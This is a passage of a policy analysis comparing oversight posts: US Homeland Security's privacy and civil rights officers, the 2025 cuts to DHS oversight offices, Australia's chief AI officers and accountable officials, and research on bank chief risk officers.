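One real disagreement remains, over vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan thought vagueness strengthened CPOs because executives needed an expert to interpret the law, while Waldman thought it let companies interpret the law to suit themselves. Both can happen, and the outcome probably depends on whether executives expect a regulator to check more than the paperwork. A CPO who objects to the postcodes is useful to executives who fear that the FTC will examine the software itself, but only delays the launch if they expect the FTC to ask just for the completed form.

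### Privacy officers with a statute behind them

Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the federal government's first statutory privacy officer when it created the department in 2002. The officer must ensure that the department's technology sustains privacy protections. Under section 142 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, the officer also reports to Congress every year on matters such as complaints, and assesses the privacy effects of the department's proposed rules, including what information they would collect and how many people they would affect.

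In 2007 Congress strengthened the post. The officer can see any departmental record relevant to the job and decide what to investigate, though the inspector general may take over a case. The officer can also subpoena documents from people and companies outside the federal government, but only with the secretary's approval.

Under the U.S. Code (2021), the officer also reports directly to Congress, and neither the secretary nor OMB may comment on or change the reports first. A secretary who removes or transfers the officer must promptly tell both houses and give the reasons. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the officer to tell two congressional committees within 30 days if the secretary refuses a subpoena.

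These rules make dismissing a troublesome officer embarrassing but not illegal. A secretary could dismiss the CPO for giving unwelcome advice and comply with section 142 by writing to Congress to say so. European law forbids organisations from dismissing their DPOs for that reason.

A separate law, section 2000ee-1 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires several departments and agencies, including Justice, Defense, State, the Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA, to have senior officers for privacy and civil liberties. The agency head must give these officers the resources they need, tell them about proposed policy changes and make sure that decision-makers consult them. The officers must report to Congress at least once a year on the advice they gave and how the agency responded. M-25-21 does not require such an account from CAIOs.

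The law also bans reprisals against people who complain or disclose information to a privacy or civil liberties officer, such as an analyst who reports a secret database. The ban does not explicitly protect the officer who then objects to the database.

Neither law lets the privacy officer veto a project. The officer has no power like the CAIO's to refuse a waiver, and has to rely on investigation, persuasion and access to Congress.

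### The passport and the visitor form

Bamberger and Mulligan's 2008 article compares two agencies that planned to put radio frequency identification (RFID) chips in travel documents. A reader can collect data from these small chips without touching them, which speeds up border checks. But a stranger with a hidden reader might also be able to read or track the chips, which is known as skimming.

Both agencies were subject to the E-Government Act of 2002, which required an agency to carry out a privacy impact assessment before it developed or bought a system containing information about identifiable people. OMB's guidance required the assessment to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain the final design, but it let agencies decide whether to extend this protection to foreigners. Homeland Security could therefore have argued that it did not have to do an assessment for foreign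 visitors, but it did one, and it was much the better of the two agencies' assessments.

| | State Department's electronic passport | Homeland Security's US-VISIT |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried the chip | US passport holders | Foreign visitors crossing land borders |
| What the chip held | The details on the passport's data page and a photograph | A number linked to a record in the department's database |
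| Privacy assessment | Seven paragraphs, on less than two pages | Two documents, of eight and 33 pages |
| Discussion of risks | None, and no mention of RFID | Charts of threats and safeguards, with details of data flows and access |
| Outside views | Public comments on the proposed rule | Comments on the assessment, and meetings between the CPO and privacy and immigration groups |
| Later changes | Shielding in the cover, a locking code and encryption | Later assessments and the design reflected the groups' concerns |

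State Department staff had discussed skimming as early as January 2003, but the department did not order tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. That same month it published a proposed rule that rejected encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could read on the data page. This did not address the main objection, since a thief normally has to get hold of a passport to read its data page.

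The department added the safeguards only after public criticism, and the launch slipped by a year. Bamberger and Mulligan noted that the department still never considered whether RFID was the right technology. The public comments constrained the project, but they came after the department had chosen a design and could only lead to additions to it.

Homeland Security abandoned the RFID tags in February 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believed that the privacy assessments and continuing outside scrutiny greatly helped bring this about. They may be right, but GAO also reported that the technology could not confirm that the person leaving the country was the person who had entered, because it tracked the form and not the visitor. The department would probably have had to drop the tags even if nobody had raised a privacy concern. The changes to the design are therefore better evidence of the CPO's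 influence than the end of the project is.

### Why Homeland Security did better

Bamberger and Mulligan gave most of the credit to the department's first CPO, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, and to the position she held. She had been a privacy officer at the Department of Commerce and worked at the internet company DoubleClick. She reported directly to Secretary Tom Ridge, sat on his senior leadership team and had his support.

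Kelly also read her legal powers more broadly than the text of the law clearly allowed. In 2002 the law required an annual report to Congress but did not yet say that the report had to go there directly. Kelly argued that her office's reports should not go through the secretary or OMB's normal review. She kept the department and the White House from editing her office's privacy assessments and reports, although the annual report did go through a review. She could therefore warn colleagues that Congress, the press and the public might hear about a problem.

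At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration, a career diplomat, was responsible for privacy along with many other duties. After he became ambassador to Panama in 2005, the post was vacant for more than a year. Some of the civil servants who handled privacy day to day were experienced, but none had Kelly's rank or access. A witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2008) said that the department's privacy programme had "lacked vision, direction and resources for several years".

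Kelly also staffed her office differently, hiring lawyers, technologists and people who had run privacy programmes in business, and placing privacy officers in the department's operating divisions. US-VISIT had its own privacy officer. Someone who works with a project team can question the choice of chip before the team signs a contract, while a lawyer in a central office may see only the finished plan.

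The final part of the explanation is an advisory committee of outside privacy and security experts, which Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up. It met quarterly and could ask officials from across the department to explain their projects. Bamberger and Mulligan cited psychological research which found that people think through objections more carefully when they must justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know. But the department did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005, after both US-VISIT assessments in the comparison, so the committee cannot explain why those assessments were so thorough. It may have influenced later scrutiny of the tags.

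OMB's oversight doesn't explain the difference either, because it was weak at both agencies. President Bill Clinton had appointed a chief counsellor for privacy at OMB, but President George W. Bush did not keep the post. OMB left privacy to a policy analyst with little power to challenge an agency. Bamberger and Mulligan contrasted this with the oversight of environmental impact statements, which many agencies had also resisted at first. Agencies took those statements seriously once courts began to block projects with inadequate ones and a White House council began to coordinate the work. By 2008 nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court.

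Two projects are a small basis for a general theory, and the departments differed in other ways. Homeland Security was new, so its CPO did not have to change decades of habit. Politicians were also watching US-VISIT closely. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman accused the department of breaking the law by failing to complete and publish an assessment of the programme's biometric technology. The first of the two assessments came out the following month, so Kelly's office may have been responding partly to Lieberman.

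The department's wider record was also poor. GAO found that it had not assessed the privacy risks of ADVISE, a data-mining tool. In fiscal year 2006, 76% of the Homeland Security systems that needed an assessment had no complete or current one, among the worst rates in the government. These figures may be unreliable, since the State Department reported assessing 151% of its systems, but they suggest that a strong CPO had more influence over a prominent programme than over everyday compliance.

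The office's strength also depended on the people in charge. After Kelly resigned, the post was empty for ten months. Her successor, Hugo Teufel III, had little background in privacy policy beyond routine legal work and asserted the office's authority less. The new secretary, Michael Chertoff, also set up a central policy office that took over some of the privacy office's influence. Bamberger and Mulligan wanted Congress to write more of the officer's independence into law so that it would depend less on a supportive secretary. The 2007 changes tried to do roughly that.

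### Influence without authority

Schlanger's theory of "Offices of Goodness", which covers privacy and civil rights offices, explains how an office that can't give orders may still change decisions. Schlanger lists nine tools: joining working groups, clearing documents, giving advice, training staff, reviewing programmes, investigating complaints, talking to outside groups, producing documents and reporting to Congress.

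Suppose the benefits agency has a civil rights office, and the fraud office wants the secretary to approve the scoring software. If the civil rights office has clearance authority, its staff must sign off before the proposal can reach the secretary. They may not be able to refuse indefinitely, but a two-week delay could make the fraud team miss its launch date, so the team may prefer to remove the postcodes. Complaints from claimants would give the civil rights office evidence that the fraud team lacks. And if the team knows that the civil rights office will describe the dispute in its next report to Congress, it may settle before the report is due.

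In *Soft Institutional Design* (2013), a Jotwell review of Schlanger's article, law professor Adrian Vermeule compared such reports to fire alarms. Agencies that don't want the alarm pulled will deal with objections in advance. Vermeule was also struck by how much an office could achieve merely by being present. Officials have limited time and attention, and they often overlook civil rights because nobody raises them, not because they intend to violate them. Vermeule thought such an office could do a lot about this neglect, even if it could not stop deliberate abuse.

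The achievements that Schlanger claims for Homeland Security's civil rights office mostly fit this description. Schlanger's *What's Behind DHS's Abuses* credits the office with a key role in improving the department's policies against sexual abuse in immigration detention and in helping people who don't speak English. Its staff also raised the alarm, first inside the government and then outside it, when the first Trump administration separated families at the border without recording where their members were. Schlanger used to head the office and so is not a neutral witness, but does not claim that it could stop a determined secretary. Bloomberg Law's *Fears of Migrant Abuse Rise as Trump Cuts Civil Rights Office* likewise reports that most of the office's findings were only recommendations.

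Schlanger warned that these offices can become powerless, for example if managers stop inviting them to meetings or cut their staff. They can also attend every meeting but adopt the agency's outlook and stop objecting. Avoiding one failure can make the other more likely, because an official who objects to everything will soon stop being invited, while one who compromises to keep being invited may end up approving nearly everything. Schlanger concluded that both influence and commitment depend on support from outside the agency, such as from Congress, the White House, courts or advocacy groups.

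### Homeland Security's oversight offices since 2025

On 21 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would close its civil rights office and two ombudsman's offices, one for conditions in immigration detention and one for problems with immigration applications. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group whose lawyers later challenged the closures, the department planned to fire nearly all of the offices' employees. Schlanger put the number at about 300. ProPublica reported that the department fired most of the civil rights office's 150 staff and froze about 600 investigations.

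The department gave a reason besides saving money. Its spokeswoman said that the offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations", as CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* reported. Schlanger replied that this was their whole point. The spokeswoman's statement is unusual evidence that the offices did constrain the department, since it came from people who disliked the result. But a department that wants to justify closing such offices has a reason to exaggerate how much they got in the way.

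The civil rights staff had tried to save the office by being more cautious. According to ProPublica, they avoided language that Trump's appointees might dislike, hesitated to open complaints on controversial cases and began to present their work as protecting the department from legal trouble. At one meeting, the department's top lawyer suggested that a programme Congress had required might justify civil charges under a law against organised crime. The staff's caution was the second kind of failure that Schlanger described, and it didn't prevent the first.

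Three non-profit organisations sued on 24 April 2025. At a hearing in May, Judge Ana Reyes told the department's lawyers to make clear publicly that it was not abolishing the offices. RFK Human Rights, one of the plaintiffs, reported in its press release *DHS Reverses Decision to Abolish Three Key Civil Rights Offices* that the department then added short notes to the offices' web pages saying they would remain open.

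The notes did not restore the offices' staffing. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a Federal News Network report from late May that the department planned to run the offices with "skinny" staffs. It also notes that the detention ombudsman's website went down and came back marked as an archive, although the law that created the office was still in force.

Both sides later asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, as Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* shows. The lawsuit was still ongoing in January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. In March 2026, *Denouncing into the Void*, a report by Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan for two migration and human rights groups, described the first year after the cuts as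 the "dismantling" of the department's internal oversight.

The privacy office kept operating, but in December 2025 it made the department's work harder to examine. It ordered staff to label as drafts all future privacy threshold analyses, which are short forms describing how a new system uses personal data. The label would let the department withhold them under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts some documents that officials write before making a decision. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure* summarises reporting by Wired that the department removed several career privacy and records officials at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) who had questioned whether the order was legal.

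The Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out that the order covered signed, completed analyses, and that the department had released such documents before. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued in *WIRED* (2026) that the law requires officials to black out particular passages, not withhold whole documents. The threshold analysis is often the first record of a new surveillance tool, so withholding it delays questions from journalists and legislators.

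Another privacy official left in April 2026. Joffe-Block (2026), in *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS*, reported that a key privacy officer had resigned while the Justice Department was preparing to give Homeland Security sensitive voter records that it had been trying to force states to hand over. Such a resignation may draw attention to a project, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next one. Wilkinson reported that the department's revised AI directive in September let its CAIO waive any requirement. By then, the offices most likely to object had lost staff and influence.

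### What the statutory protections achieved

The statutes did help the civil rights office survive in name. Because Congress had created it, outsiders could argue in court that the department had no power to abolish it, and the department had to say publicly that it would stay open. Outsiders could not have made that argument for an office that existed only because of an OMB memorandum, as the CAIO's does.

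The law did much less to protect the office's ability to work. It requires the department to provide the necessary resources but doesn't set a staffing level. According to Schlanger, the administration also argued that Congress had required a civil rights "Officer", not an "Office", so one person might be enough. Schlanger called this nonsense because one person could not carry out all the duties in the statute. That seems right in practice, but a judge can more easily order a department to keep an office open than decide how many investigators it needs.

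Schlanger also saw a plan behind the cuts in Project 2025, a set of conservative proposals published before Trump's second term. It suggested moving the remaining civil rights work to the department's lawyers and letting each bureau investigate complaints against itself. The officer would mainly tell people where to complain. The department could then claim the officer's advice was confidential legal advice and try to keep it from Congress. The officer would keep the post but lose most of the nine tools.

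The reporting rules are weak in a different way, because they work only if someone acts on the reports. Kelly's threat to go to Congress carried weight because the secretary supported her and at least one senator was paying attention. A secretary who describes oversight staff as adversaries is unlikely to worry about a critical report unless Congress might respond by cutting funding or holding hearings.

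Legal independence also does little when the CPO's office favours secrecy, because it can only protect an officer who wants to object. Section 142 lets the CPO report to Congress without the secretary's edits, but the order to label the analyses as drafts came from the CPO's own office.

The protections seem to have had some value. Offices with the same legal protections apparently helped improve detention policies and language services under earlier administrations, when the problem was more often neglect. The 2025 cuts, by contrast, were a deliberate decision by the department's leaders, the kind of threat that both Schlanger and Vermeule thought such offices could not withstand.

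The secretary must notify Congress when removing the department's CPO, but not when removing privacy officials in its bureaus, who see surveillance projects first and may be the first to object. Congress could fairly easily extend the requirement to cover them. If it had covered the officials removed at CBP, the secretary would have had to give Congress written reasons.

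## What happens when promotion and oversight are separate jobs?

Australia's national departments and agencies must each fill two AI posts, while a US agency fills one. An "accountable official" makes sure the agency follows the government's AI rules, and a chief AI officer gets it to use more AI. The government prefers agencies to appoint a different person to each post. Nearly all agencies had filled both posts by July 2026, but some gave both to one person, and in others the accountable official also runs the IT department.

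### What each official must do

The accountable official came first. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets policy on government technology, required agencies to name one by the end of November 2024. The official had to make sure the agency followed the AI policy, tell the DTA about new high-risk uses and act as its contact. The DTA's *Standard for accountable officials*, which set the original rules for the post, did not make the official responsible for the agency's uses of AI.

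A second version, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), took effect that December and spread the work more widely. The DTA's accompanying *Standard for accountability* requires each AI use covered by the policy to have an "accountable use case owner", who carries out an impact assessment and monitors the system. Owners register their uses with the accountable official, and their agency sends the register to the DTA every six months.

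Katy Gallagher, the minister for finance and the public service, announced the CAIOs in November 2025. The government's AI plan lists their appointment among its "actions to drive adoption" (Digital Transformation Agency, *What we plan to achieve*). The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies, describes a leader who challenges risk aversion and "default assumptions". The CAIO doesn't have to be a technical expert.

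| | Accountable official | Chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Implement the AI policy and report high-risk uses | Promote adoption and find new uses |
| Who can hold the post | One official, several officials or the chair of a committee | One official |
| Minimum rank | None, but the holder should have "authority and influence" | Senior Executive Service, level 1 |
| Central contact | The DTA | A new adoption unit in the Department of Finance |
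| Power to stop a use | None listed | None listed |

An agency must give the job of promoting AI to one identifiable senior executive, but it can divide oversight among several people of any rank. Under the information pack, CAIOs are to work with the "risk boundaries" that accountable officials set, but the DTA's standard gives those officials no power to enforce them. Under the standard, reporting a high-risk use is also "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting" it.

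The accountable official's role under the standard goes beyond oversight to include building a culture that balances risk management with innovation, and the policy itself aims at "accelerated and sustainable adoption". Australia has therefore created a role dedicated to promoting adoption, at least on paper, but no role equally dedicated to restraint.

### Who reviews a risky use

Suppose an Australian benefits agency wants the fraud-scoring software. The CAIO may have suggested it. The fraud office, as the use case owner, writes the impact assessment. If it finds a high inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards), the accountable official must notify the DTA.

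If the risk is still high with safeguards in place, the case goes to a central AI Review Committee, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June. Its six members include the privacy commissioner and the head of the government's AI Safety Institute. The committee advises the agency deploying the system before launch, but that agency remains responsible and can go ahead anyway because the advice isn't binding.

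Neither AI official's post carries the power to block the launch. A US CAIO can at least refuse a waiver. The fraud office also has some influence over whether the committee sees the software, because the office's own assessment helps determine how much risk remains. An agency can refer other uses it considers sensitive, complex or novel to the committee, but that depends on someone in the agency wanting the advice.

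The central budget also favours promotion. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary hearings, lists four-year funding of A$28.9 million for the adoption unit and A$7.7 million for the DTA to strengthen AI governance and set up the committee. The nearly four-to-one ratio may overstate the imbalance, because the figures exclude agencies' spending on their own reviews and the adoption unit is also supposed to promote safe use.

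### Who got the jobs

In December 2025 reporters asked 30 departments and agencies how they would fill the new post. *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (iTnews, 2025) covers the 14 that described their plans. Seven had given the role to an existing senior executive or planned to, three wanted a standalone CAIO, and four were undecided. The Australian Federal Police and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, intended to have one person serve as both CAIO and accountable official.

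Most agencies left the appointment until the last few weeks. On 22 May 2026, only 37 of the 104 bodies required to appoint a CAIO had told the Department of Finance that they had done so. By 1 July, after two new agencies had joined the list, the figure was 104 of 106, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). Another 18 of the 74 government corporations, for which the appointment was optional, had named one. By November, GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* page listed 123 bodies with a CAIO.

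Dozens of agencies appointed chief AI officers in the same fortnight in June, so many probably added the title to someone's existing job rather than recruiting a new executive. Information Age understood that the holders would get no extra pay.

GovAI's list doesn't show how many agencies combined the two posts, and there seems to be no official count. Individual agencies publish some details in their AI transparency statements. APS AI Tracker, a website that uses AI models to summarise changes in those statements, has pages on ASIC, the Australian Electoral Commission, the Department of Social Services, the Administrative Review Tribunal, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission and the Australian Digital Health Agency. The table adds three agencies from other sources, and the nine are not a representative sample.

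| Agency | Chief AI officer | Accountable official |
|---|---|---|
| ASIC | Head of data, analytics and AI | The same person |
| IP Australia (patents and trademarks) | Deputy director general | The same person |
| Federal Police (plan in December 2025) | Head of technology, data and strategy | The same person |
| Foreign Affairs and Trade (December 2025) | An executive who reports to the CIO | CIO |
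| Social Services | A separate officer | CIO |
| Administrative Review Tribunal | Chief data and AI officer | CIO |
| Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission | Chief data and analytics officer | Chief digital information officer and director of AI |
| Digital Health Agency | A separate officer | Branch manager for architecture |
| Electoral Commission | CIO | Head of corporate services and governance |

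At Foreign Affairs, Social Services and the tribunal, the CIO oversees AI and someone else promotes it. The tribunal gave the oversight job to its chief operating officer in late 2025 but returned it to the CIO within about three months. In this group, only the Electoral Commission has its technology chief promote AI and someone from law or risk oversee it.

### Official advice on the conflict

The Department of Finance acknowledged the conflict from the start. Its pack compares the two posts to a brake and an accelerator, and says an official who holds both must manage the tensions of being "both advocate and guardian". It recommends that the agency explicitly state its expectations and its strategies for managing those tensions. The pack gives smaller organisations as an example of where the posts may be combined, but it sets no general test for combining them and suggests no strategies.

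The pack also says that an accountable official who becomes CAIO could focus too much on risk and compliance, "stifling innovation". It doesn't mention the opposite danger, that someone under pressure to show results from AI might be lax about safeguards. The preference for two people therefore seems to be at least as much about protecting the promoter as protecting the overseer. Matt Yannopoulos, who heads the department, told a Senate hearing that appointing CAIOs was not about "distributing governance, or diluting it".

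The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* recommends that each department's chief data officer have a lead role in both AI adoption and AI governance, which combines promotion and oversight, as the US does. But Canada's CIOs remain responsible for managing IT, so where a department has both officers, different people can oversee AI and manage IT. Under this guidance, a department without a chief data officer can give the work to whoever manages its data or digital services.

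### The case for two people

When promotion and oversight are separate jobs, someone has a clear duty to look for problems. An officer who holds both jobs can launch ten systems, postpone two reviews and describe this as a sensible balance, and may believe it. An official who is accountable for oversight and has no adoption targets would find the delay harder to justify. Parliament and auditors would also know whom to ask about the two postponed reviews.

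Australia has weakened the advantage of separating promotion from oversight by letting agencies split the oversight job and by giving the impact assessment to the use case owner. There also seems to be no public case of an accountable official stopping a system that a CAIO wanted. This is weak evidence of failure, because most CAIOs had been in the job for only about five months by December 2026, and agencies don't have to publish refusals.

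Agencies' promises to the public offer a rough test of what separating the two jobs does. The Electoral Commission has separate posts, and one official oversees AI from outside the technology division. Until 2026 it promised not to use AI in any interaction with the public. By August it had narrowed the promise, saying only that AI would not independently give authoritative advice or make decisions in those interactions. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* describes a similar change at the media regulator, which appointed a CAIO in February. By June the regulator had dropped a commitment not to plan AI for services the public uses directly, but it had added a promise that AI would not make final enforcement decisions without human judgement.

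Neither change proves that the CAIO prevailed over the accountable official. Agencies were rewriting their statements for the new policy anyway, and a total ban on public-facing AI may have been too strict. Some agencies also added limits. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* records that the department named its chief data officer as CAIO and, in the same rewrite, promised human review of any AI decision that affects an individual.

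The other main argument for separation is that people shouldn't review their own projects. Australia's separation of promotion from oversight often doesn't help much here, because a department CIO who serves as the accountable official usually buys or runs the systems they have to oversee. That conflict of interest would almost certainly disqualify them from serving as a data protection officer under the European test in the X-FAB case.

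At Foreign Affairs, as iTnews pointed out, the CAIO is supposed to challenge the decisions of the CIO, who is also the CAIO's boss. That may weaken promotion, and it may not strengthen restraint either, because the CIO would presumably share the credit for whatever the CAIO launches.

### The case against

An overseer who isn't involved in planning may learn of a system too late to change it. In a July 2026 speech to the chairs of agencies' audit committees, Lucy Poole, a deputy head of the DTA, said a committee that turns up only at the end is practising "absence" rather than independence. Poole (2026) also warned that if managers see a committee as friction, they may bring it projects later, describe them more narrowly or go around it. Managers could easily treat an accountable official the same way.

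Combining the posts doesn't reliably solve this. IP Australia's deputy director general was already its accountable official when the agency also made them chief AI officer in February 2026. The Australian National Audit Office examined the agency's AI that year and found that, of 30 AI tools in use, 13 had finished and approved risk assessments, five had drafts and 12 had none on record. The agency had also bought licences for six generative AI products that were missing from its inventory.

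The audit doesn't show that combining the posts caused the backlog. Many of the tools were older than the rules, and the agency had begun assessing them before it had a CAIO. Other agencies had backlogs too. An earlier ANAO audit found that 74% of the AI models in use at the tax office had no completed data ethics assessment in August 2024, before either post existed. None of IP Australia's tools decides whether someone gets a patent, and the auditors judged its use of AI in the patent process largely effective.

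In April 2026, two months after combining the posts, IP Australia released a chatbot for the public and told the auditors that it had paused its checks on older tools until it finished an internal review of AI governance. It had assessed the chatbot, so it wasn't ignoring risk altogether. But adoption continued while part of the oversight work stopped, as critics of a combined post would expect.

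IP Australia gave a different argument for its choice, which was that appointing two people would create a "dichotomy" between encouraging AI and being accountable for its risks, and damage its risk culture. The worry is reasonable, because the information pack says that "CAIOs' job is to push" and leaves it to accountable officials to make sure the pushing is safe. A CAIO could conclude that harm is someone else's problem. If the benefits agency's software then wrongly flagged thousands of claimants, the CAIO could say that the accountable official had raised no objection, and the official could say that the fraud office had done the assessment.

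One way to deal with both problems is to make the two officials decide together. In December 2025 two accountable officials chaired the Department of Finance's own AI committee. A later statement, which ANU Cybernetics reproduces, lists the department's accountable official and its CAIO as joint chairs. The overseer hears about projects early, and the promoter has to take responsibility for decisions about risk. The drawback is that the promoter shares control of the body that is supposed to supervise AI. The arrangement probably works well if the two have similar rank and either can take a disagreement to the head of the department.

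The last objection is that small agencies can't spare two senior people. This is fair for a body with a few dozen staff, but the agencies known to have combined the posts are much larger. IP Australia has about 1,100 staff, and ASIC and the Federal Police have more. All three had enough executives to separate the posts but chose not to.

Agencies mostly give the titles to people who already work there, so keeping the posts separate need not cost much. The Electoral Commission uses two existing executives, as Foreign Affairs did in December 2025. Unlike the one at Foreign Affairs, the commission's overseer comes from corporate services and governance and doesn't run the technology.

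## Which features of the post matter most?

An officer's standing inside the organisation and support from outside it seem to matter most, though each has failed in some cases. Creating the post alone appears to do little. Researchers have measured the effects of risk officers at banks, but most evidence on chief AI officers, data protection officers and privacy officers comes from surveys and individual cases.

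The table compares the formal rules for seven posts on eight features that might help an officer restrain an organisation.

| Feature | CAIO, 2024 | CAIO, 2025 | DPO under the GDPR | DPO of an EU institution | Homeland Security CPO | Typical corporate CPO | Australia's accountable official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mixed | Mixed, promotion first | Single | Single | Single | Usually single | Mainly oversight |
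| Reporting line | Not specified | Not specified | Top management | Top management | Secretary | Company decides | Not specified |
| Protection from dismissal | None | None | Covers dismissal for doing the job | Fixed term; regulator must consent to early dismissal | Secretary must give Congress reasons | None | None listed |
| Freedom from instructions | None | None | Yes | Yes | Partial: chooses investigations and reports to Congress unedited | None | None listed |
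| Power to stop a use | Can refuse waivers; only the CAIO can exempt a listed use | Can refuse waivers and pilots, and reopen exemptions | None | None | None | Company decides | None listed |
| Early access to plans | Vice-chair of AI board; helps with security approvals | Vice-chair of AI board | Right to timely involvement | Right to timely involvement | Department must share policy proposals | Company decides | Keeps a register of uses |
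| Staff and money | No minimum | No minimum | "Necessary" resources | "Necessary" resources | Resources the job needs | Company decides | No minimum |
| Outside ally | OMB, which also wants adoption | OMB, which also wants adoption | Supervisory authority | European Data Protection Supervisor | Congress | None of its own | Digital Transformation Agency, which also wants adoption |

None of these posts reliably combines the power to stop a use of AI with protection from dismissal. CAIOs can refuse a waiver, but the agency head can replace them for it. The law protects DPOs who object, but they can only advise.

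### Standing and the reporting line

Senior officers hear about plans earlier than junior ones, and colleagues find their objections harder to ignore. The best measurements of this come from banks, many of which have a chief risk officer to keep traders and lenders from taking dangerous risks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The strength of each bank's risk management was scored every year on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

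Ellul and Yerramilli compared these scores with "tail risk", a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between banks, went with tail risk 5.4% lower the next year, or a loss of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, tail risk was 13.2% lower, or a loss of about 4.1%.

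A cautious bank may both avoid risk and choose a strong officer, so the officer may not be the reason it takes less risk. The data showed some sign of this. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after a heavy loss.

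Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent attitude to risk, but not of a change in attitude. A new chief executive might cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. Higher scores were still linked with lower risk, and they concluded that changes in attitude could not entirely explain the link. But no single part of the score accounted for it. The officer's relative pay, a rough measure of power, had no significant link with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself.

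Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom the risk officer reported to at 85 large US banks. The officer reported to the board of directors at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. From July 2007 to December 2008, after accounting for differences such as size and capital, stock returns at the seven banks were about 24 percentage points higher than at the remaining 72, while returns at the six were about 28 points lower.

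These differences are very large, but the groups are tiny, so a few unusual banks could be responsible for much of them. The pattern is also odd, because the other 72 banks had either no risk officer or one who reported to someone else, and one would expect an officer with access to the chief executive to have more influence. Aebi and colleagues suggested that chief executives who want growth may neglect the risk officer's concerns, but this does not explain why having no officer would be better. They also could not rule out that cautious boards had chosen to have the officer report to them, and the outcome they studied was shareholders' returns rather than risk itself.

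The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test because it required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, whether or not they were cautious. The officer had to report directly to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that the law forced to create the post with banks that already had it. They also compared banks just above the size threshold with banks just below it.

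Neither comparison showed that the officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence of an increase. Banks became less risky after the law passed, but the new officers don't seem to have caused this. Few banks are close to the threshold, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also could not check whether banks had followed the rule on reporting lines.

The two bank studies that measured risk are compatible, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues pointed out, because one measured how strong the risk function was and the other measured whether a bank had the officer at all. A bank that doesn't want restraint can obey the law by giving the title to someone weak. This is discouraging for the CAIO mandate, which requires a title and a minimum rank but lets the agency decide most of the officer's standing.

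### A single task

An officer whose only task is oversight does not have to balance it against an adoption target. In the comparison of the electronic passport with US-VISIT, the department whose privacy official had many other duties produced the weaker assessment, though the two departments also differed in other ways.

Bank risk officers also had a single task, and some of them redefined it. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why banks that appointed chief risk officers then bought more new and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset. They argued that the officers came to the job wanting to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk, and saw derivatives as a good way to do it. In an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell said the officers had "rebranded themselves" and reduced the financial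 cushions that banks kept for safety, on the theory that these did nothing for shareholders.

The second part of their explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterwards. Other managers may have become less careful after appointing a risk officer.

M-25-21 makes promoting AI adoption the CAIO's first duty, so a CAIO who wants to be popular can focus on that without redefining the job. The post could also make an agency less careful. For example, the head of a benefits agency's fraud office might worry less about the office's scoring software because the agency has a CAIO, even if the CAIO has never looked at it.

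### Protection from dismissal and instructions

Protection from dismissal should make an officer freer to object, but evidence that it does is hard to find. German law gave the data protection officer (DPO) in the Leistritz case a strong claim to keep her job, but there seems to be no study of whether German DPOs object to more projects than DPOs in countries with weaker protection. The argument for protecting officers therefore rests mainly on the reasonable assumption that people are less willing to oppose someone who can fire them.

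The protection can also fail when an officer needs it. The European Defence Agency dismissed its DPO without the regulator's consent, and the regulator's reprimand did not restore the DPO to the post. A rule that makes it awkward to remove one officer is also little help when a department dismisses the officer's staff. The Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the jobs in three oversight offices at once. POGO's *Who's Watching DHS?* noted that Congress had created all three, and quoted the department's complaint that they had added "bureaucratic hurdles" to immigration enforcement.

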